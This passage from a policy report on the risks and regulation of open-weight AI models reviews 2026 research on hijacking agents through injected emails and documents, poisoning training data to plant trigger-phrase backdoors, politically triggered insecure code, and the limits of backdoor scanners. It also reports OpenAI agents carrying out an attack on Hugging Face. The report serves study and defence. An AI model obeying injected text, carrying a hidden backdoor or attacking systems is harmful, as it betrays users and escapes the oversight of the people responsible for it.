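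Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI's evaluation compared models by country, and one of its four American models was the open-weight gpt-oss, so it provides little evidence on whether publishing weights makes a model easier to hijack.

By July 2026 the gap had narrowed. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. The attacks tried to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI used one set of examples to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

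Public attacks are a weak test, however, because developers can prepare for them. In an earlier test, NIST found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but attacks designed for the new version succeeded far more often. CAISI therefore also used software that searched for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed ones. That comparison is less certain because it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

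CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat a well-defended model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

Attackers can practise on their own copy of an open-weight model for as long as they like without anyone noticing, but an attack that works on a poorly defended open-weight model will often fail against a better-defended closed one. The main victims would be other users of the open-weight model. If open-weight models become as hard to hijack as closed ones, practising on them should become more useful for attacking both.

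Users can also limit the damage. An agent without permission to send money or install software can't do either if someone hijacks it, whoever developed the model.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Developers train both open-weight and closed models on text from the public web, so an outsider may be able to plant a backdoor by publishing pages that a developer later collects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to attack. The team behind the paper came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

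Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They then measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already indicated noticeably worse text.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, the share assumed in one earlier study, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

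Poisoning fine-tuning data gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The researchers repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on data from an untrustworthy contractor could therefore end up with a backdoor in its own version.

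These results may not extend to larger models or more complex backdoors. Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to plant, and a backdoor that inserted subtle flaws into code might need many more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's replies from English to German. An outside attacker also cannot be sure that a developer will collect the pages or keep them after filtering.

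The developer itself faces none of these obstacles, which is why American officials worry about Chinese models in particular. But an outsider could get a backdoor into an American model too, and its developer could then publish or sell the model without knowing the backdoor was there.

### Do Chinese models write worse code for some users?

The security company CrowdStrike found evidence that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions some politically sensitive subjects. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers ran the published weights themselves and gave the model 50 programming tasks. They ran each task five times and changed only the description of whom the code was for, using 121 descriptions. With no such description, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control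 system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws.

Each description produced 250 programs, so the increase amounts to about 20 more flawed programs. With 121 descriptions, a few would look unusually bad by chance. CrowdStrike says that several, including mentions of the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, had statistically significant effects. But it gave the rate for only one, and Lawfare suspected that it had picked the most striking result. Another language model judged the programs, and it was right in about 91% of the 85 judgements that a person checked. Its error rate was therefore about as large as the increase, though errors matter less if they are equally common with and without the political description.

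R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It sometimes wrote a complete plan for the task in its reasoning and then refused. Since CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights themselves. Researchers could not have established this for a closed model.

In 2026, Booz Allen, a contractor to the American government, tested newer models for *What's in America's Code?*, comparing four Chinese open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, each model built an administration tool twice, once for an unspecified user and once for an American government agency. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities in the agency's version.

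The changes were much smaller for the other models. The increase was 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change. Claude's code improved by 18%. Overall, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude, the only American one.

Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the study's 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many tasks. This is a serious weakness, because the remaining programs are not a fair comparison if a model refuses different tasks for different users. Booz Allen also reports that the Chinese models refused every government task directed against China and accepted matching tasks directed against Russia, but its chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the China-related tasks. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that the prompts were unnatural and that the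 keywords in them may change a model's output anyway (Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*).

Neither study shows sabotage. Booz Allen says the models did not generate backdoors in the code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, lowering the quality of its work for them. A company that uses such a model should test it with realistic descriptions of its own business. It should also check the code, because R1 wrote flawed programs 19% of the time even without any trigger.

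### Can anyone find a backdoor?

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because they would have to include the trigger by chance. Access to the weights allows other methods, such as a scanner Microsoft released in February 2026. It looks for signs of a backdoor, such as unusual attention to certain phrases. The Biggish's *Microsoft scanner detects LLM backdoors via three behavioral signals* reports that the scanner works on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 200 times the size of the largest of these.

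*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by zxsimon, describes how hard it was to search for planted triggers in some large models. One method, developed by Anthropic, scored harmless decoy phrases about the same as real triggers. Comparing the altered models with the originals was more productive. This approach could help expose a tampered copy, but it cannot find a backdoor that the original developer planted, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

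Users can more easily detect tampering in a copy that should be identical to the original, because they can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's. This check doesn't work for the many fine-tuned versions that strangers publish, which are supposed to be different, or for customers who rent a model from a cloud company and never see the file. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from the version on Amazon's cloud did not. Customers therefore can't rely on a model's name alone to predict how a hosted copy will behave.

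Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). With detection this poor, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Still, the case against Chinese models on this point rests on what a developer could do rather than on a documented backdoor.

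### Would a backdoor give a state leverage?

Running a foreign model on one's own computers keeps data away from its developer, but the model can still misbehave. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that agents have access to tools, so an agent with a planted behaviour could act inside a company's network without any connection to China. Kaplan was writing for a security vendor, but the point is sound.

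A state could use a backdoor against a chosen target only if several conditions were met. The backdoor would have to survive the user's fine-tuning. The trigger would have to reach the model, either because the attacker sent it or because it occurred naturally, such as a date or the name of an agency. The model would also need enough access to do damage. If the backdoor put a flaw into code, the target would have to install the code without noticing the flaw, and the attacker would have to know where the code was running. On an isolated military network, a date could still trigger the backdoor, but the model could not send secrets out.

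Published weights are also a risky place to hide a backdoor. Everyone gets the same file, including foreign intelligence agencies, and the developer can never recall it. A better scanner in 2030 could expose a backdoor from 2026, and customers might then abandon every model from the developer's country. The developer of a closed model could change its replies to a single customer for one week and leave outsiders no file to examine. A closed model that the target trusts would therefore be the better tool for targeted sabotage.

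A backdoor, like a stockpiled exploit, makes a poor threat because a state that revealed it would prompt its targets to switch to another model. It is more useful for spying or a single surprise attack. An order to cut off access to a closed model, like the American one of June 2026, can work even when it is public.

Political bias is a more realistic form of influence because researchers have measured it in released models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The bias also affects answers about other countries. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers on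 politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.

Open weights make this bias easier to remove. One DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model others distilled from it said there was evidence (Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). But most users will probably never check for it.

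### Can developers make open weights safer to release?

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with little success. Casper says the best methods applied after the main training usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and an ordinary fine-tuning run can take thousands.

Removing dangerous material from the training text protects a model against harmful fine-tuning better than earlier methods do. Casper took part in a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University that filtered out much of the text about biological hazards. The resulting model was about ten times as resistant as models protected by those earlier methods. An attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge, which a model trained only to refuse still contains.

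Casper calls the study a proof of concept. It is hard to filter an enormous collection of text without missing dangerous passages or deleting useful ones, and hard to predict how filtering will affect a model's other abilities. An attacker may also be able to supply the missing facts in a request. Filtering will probably work less well against cyberattacks, which rely heavily on ordinary programming skill.

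A third approach, modular training, confines certain knowledge to separate parts of a model so that the developer can leave those parts out. For example, a developer could publish a model without its dangerous biological knowledge and give the complete version only to approved laboratories. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called research on modular training by Anthropic and the software company AE Studio promising, but he gave no results. The important test is how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore the missing ability. If restoring it takes much less fine-tuning than teaching it to a model that never had the knowledge, some of that knowledge must have remained in the published parts.

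Developers could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on their own servers. This would let them monitor its use and refuse requests, as long as attackers can't rebuild the missing layers. But users would depend on the developer as much as they do with a closed model.

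## Should the release of capable weights be restricted?

Restricting release could do the most good when a model helps people make biological weapons, because society cannot respond to a new disease as quickly as to a software flaw. But a country that restricts only its own developers achieves little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable weights. By early December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had banned open-weight releases, and the American government had left them out of its voluntary review of new models.

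### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If an attacker could get the same help from last year's models, withholding a new one protects nobody. Most people in this debate accept some form of marginal-risk test, but the result can differ depending on whether the test is applied to a single release or a series of releases.

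On the exploit-building test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. A regulator that blocked only models scoring more than 10 points above the best existing open-weight model would allow Kimi K3, then three later models that each added 8 points. The last of them would score 56%, about the same as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The same rule would have blocked that last model if it had come directly after GLM-5.2.

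The regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed starting point, such as GLM-5.2's score. It would then block the first model after Kimi K3. But blocking that model would prevent little harm if a developer in another country published a similar one a month later. A developer deciding alone can reasonably ask what its own release adds, but an agreement that could stop all such releases should consider what they add together.

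An open-weight release adds less risk if attackers can already get the same help from a closed model with poor safeguards. FAR.AI found a way past Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58 but found none for Claude Fable 5, so the release should be compared with the worst-protected closed model of similar ability.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

After the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports suggested that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Krikorian of Mozilla counted 35 companies behind the letter when Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it, and a copy from August lists more than 270 organisations. Anthropic did not sign. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic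 CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want it to accept distillation as a normal technique and address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures.

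In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that publishing weights makes no difference to that danger, because the worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His secondary fears are misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, and models that behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects.

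Amodei called for the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei rejects a ban, but a strict mandatory test could still prevent developers from publishing the most capable weights. A closed developer whose model turns out to be dangerous can sell access behind filters, but an open-weight developer will have no equivalent until someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails the test.

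The signatories' alternative, protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", is also vague. If a laboratory demonstration is enough, they could accept much of Amodei's testing. If they mean harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late, because anyone can copy the weights once they are released.

### Who would profit?

Nvidia gains from open-weight models because they create demand for its chips beyond a handful of large developers, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains. Many other signatories either rent out computers that run these models or build products on them. DoorDash, for example, uses several families of Chinese models.

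David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its closed-model business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal. The limits on chips and distillation that he does support would also help Anthropic by slowing some of its cheapest competitors.

OpenAI and Google have much the same interest as Anthropic but signed the letter. Signing committed them to little, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish weights. CNN reports that neither company joined the alliance for open AI security tools that Nvidia launched. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. That effect was probably small while open-weight models accounted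 for only about 4% of revenue, but it could grow as customers spend more on them. People who want frontier development to slow down might welcome this effect.

### When is it worth waiting?

Critics and supporters agree that nobody can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, adds that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose. It also warns against taking the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because people may discover a dangerous ability only after the weights are public.

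Testing a model before release is worth the delay if it prevents more expected harm than the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose a model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, and there is a 10% chance that it has an unnoticed ability that would cause 50 units of harm. Three months of testing loses 3 units of benefit. If the tests would certainly reveal the ability, they prevent an expected 5 units of harm, so waiting is worthwhile. If the chance is only 5%, the expected harm is 2.5 units and immediate release is better. If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model during those three months, waiting prevents little of the harm.

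The signatories point out that closed models are not safe by default either, since attackers can break into a developer's systems and steal the weights. Publishing stolen weights does the same permanent damage as an open release, but a closed developer can at least try to prevent the theft.

### Would a ban on use reach attackers?

Amodei opposes a ban on business use partly because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be planning attacks. Criminals could still download the same weights. He is right about misuse, but many supporters of such bans aim instead to keep hidden flaws out of important systems and avoid dependence on China.

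On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work. They also wanted to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A ban could achieve this because government agencies and their contractors would have to obey it.

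However, the evidence that Chinese models endanger those systems is thin. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the lawmakers' report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. The report warns that security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, a precaution that also makes sense with American models.

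A wider ban would be expensive. The report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs raised prices in the United States while Chinese carmakers won markets abroad. The comparison fits a general ban better than a ban limited to government systems.

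### Are closed providers single points of failure?

The letter's signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure for society. Two events in 2026 support them. In June, an American order cut off every user of Claude Fable 5, and in July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack.

Open weights remove the danger that a provider will stop serving its customers, but if thousands of companies build on the same Qwen model, a flaw in it still affects them all.

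This argument is also compatible with delaying the release of the most capable weights. A rule that delayed only models as capable as Mythos Preview would still have left Hugging Face with access to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

### Defence in software and in biology

The claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers is most plausible for software. Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and a patch takes almost no effort to copy. But maintainers of open-source software have fallen far behind in patching the flaws that AI models find.

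In biology, defenders have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, to show that this takes years even in the best case. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon.

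It is uncertain how much a model would help an attacker, because the attacker would still need equipment and laboratory skills. Amodei treats the danger as something to test before release, not as an established fact. Testing is harder in biology than in software. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let it make a dangerous virus, so they have to infer the risk from written questions or experiments with harmless organisms.

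Opponents of restrictions often do not address biological risks. The letter's claim that openness helps defenders covers only cybersecurity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security, but it does not discuss biological weapons. It also wrongly blames Claude for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out. The case for open weights may be sound for cybersecurity, but it does not address the concern about biology.

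### What could each measure achieve?

| Measure | What it could do | What it would miss | If only one country adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using certain models | Keep suspected flaws out of government and business systems | Criminals and foreign users | Can protect that country's own systems |
| Ban on releasing capable weights | Stop new releases by developers who must obey the law | Foreign releases and existing copies | Fails against misuse if foreign weights are as good |
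| Testing before release | Reveal dangerous abilities before publication | Abilities that the tests do not detect | Fails against misuse if foreign developers skip the tests |
| Delayed or staged release | Give defenders more time | Dangers that take longer to fix | Fails if others publish sooner |
| Limits on chips | Slow the training of new models, including foreign ones | Weights that are already public | Works only if that country controls the supply |
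| Public funding of domestic open models | Reduce dependence on foreign developers | Misuse | Can work |
| Better defences | Reduce harm from any model, open or closed | Neglected systems and threats without a quick remedy | Protects that country, and others that can copy its patches |

An American ban on release would not cover most of the strongest open-weight models, because they come from China. It could increase American dependence on them by stopping domestic competitors. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says members of Congress from both parties have repeatedly proposed licensing only low-risk frontier models for open release. It opposes these proposals, which it says would make it a crime to upload, or even download, an unlicensed model. A licensing law might also face a free-speech challenge in American courts, although weights may get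 less protection than the algorithms behind them.

Mandatory testing is also limited by national borders. Amodei says it would have to be global to work, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which stronger evidence of safety would allow a more open release. This would avoid treating small and highly capable models alike, but a developer could evade the rules by publishing from a country that doesn't have them.

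The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. If users patch half of the unpatched systems every two months, a two-week delay, like the one Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3, would reduce the number of exposed systems by about 16%. A six-month delay would reduce it by about 88%. Both figures assume that a patch already exists.

Limits on chips can affect developers beyond the reach of American law, but they have to work before anyone publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about export controls in general. Just Security argues that such controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once people around the world are improving published models. Chip limits also slow the development of harmless models as much as that of dangerous ones.

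Public funding addresses dependence more directly. Uren considers support for American open-weight models the best idea in the House report, because companies without a good domestic alternative will keep choosing Chinese ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make safer American models a national priority. Safer models could protect the ordinary users who choose them but would not stop attackers from using whichever model helps them most.

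Better defences can reduce harm whatever other countries do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. These organisations often lack the staff to install patches quickly, so that help could matter as much as finding more flaws.

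### The American review framework

The same order created the review system for new models. The National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for publishing a model. It sets no threshold for biological abilities.

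The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, but officials did when applying it. On 4 August they told leading AI companies that the framework would not cover Chinese developers' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's sources said the framework excluded all open models "at least for now". Officials told CNN they were not preparing a ban on Chinese models.

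There are some practical reasons for the exemption. Chinese developers might not volunteer for tests by an American spy agency, and the government may already have tested a closed model of similar ability months earlier. But a review is more valuable before a release that can't be undone, and American developers such as Meta and Amazon could take part.

Outsiders cannot check exactly what the framework covers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published it in mid-October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave companies. If the government later extends the framework to open weights, the large closed developers will know the rules better than the companies newly subject to them.

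The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary only in name. Its evidence includes the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which came ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any order restricting a model, including an open-weight one. For now, the pressure is mainly on closed developers.

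On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised internal controls, outside audits and monitoring of models during training and use, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Developers cannot fully keep the monitoring promise for open-weight models.

### European and state rules

The EU's AI Act does not require permission to publish weights. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing some technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. Amazon's licence for Ergo would probably not qualify, because it restricts some large companies. Developers that qualify must still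 have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that, so the most capable open-weight models may not be exempt.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code recognises the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release and puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and warnings to later users. The code is voluntary, but the EU can penalise developers that break the Act.

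Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans for their most advanced models and report serious incidents. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not their developers publish the weights, and it doesn't ban publishing them. According to ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model had reached that threshold by October.

### Proposals in Congress

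Congress may replace or override state laws. According to Stan, a Senate draft from September would have done so and let the federal government block unsafe models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November to override only weaker state laws.

The strictest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require government permission to develop or distribute certain advanced models, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. A new department could order developers to change or disable dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Developers could not change or disable every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so for these models the bill would depend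 on preventing release. The bill was still in committee in November.

Any new restriction would face opposition from the White House and much of the software industry. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to such models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Limits on chip sales may have a better chance, because leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the annual defence bill.
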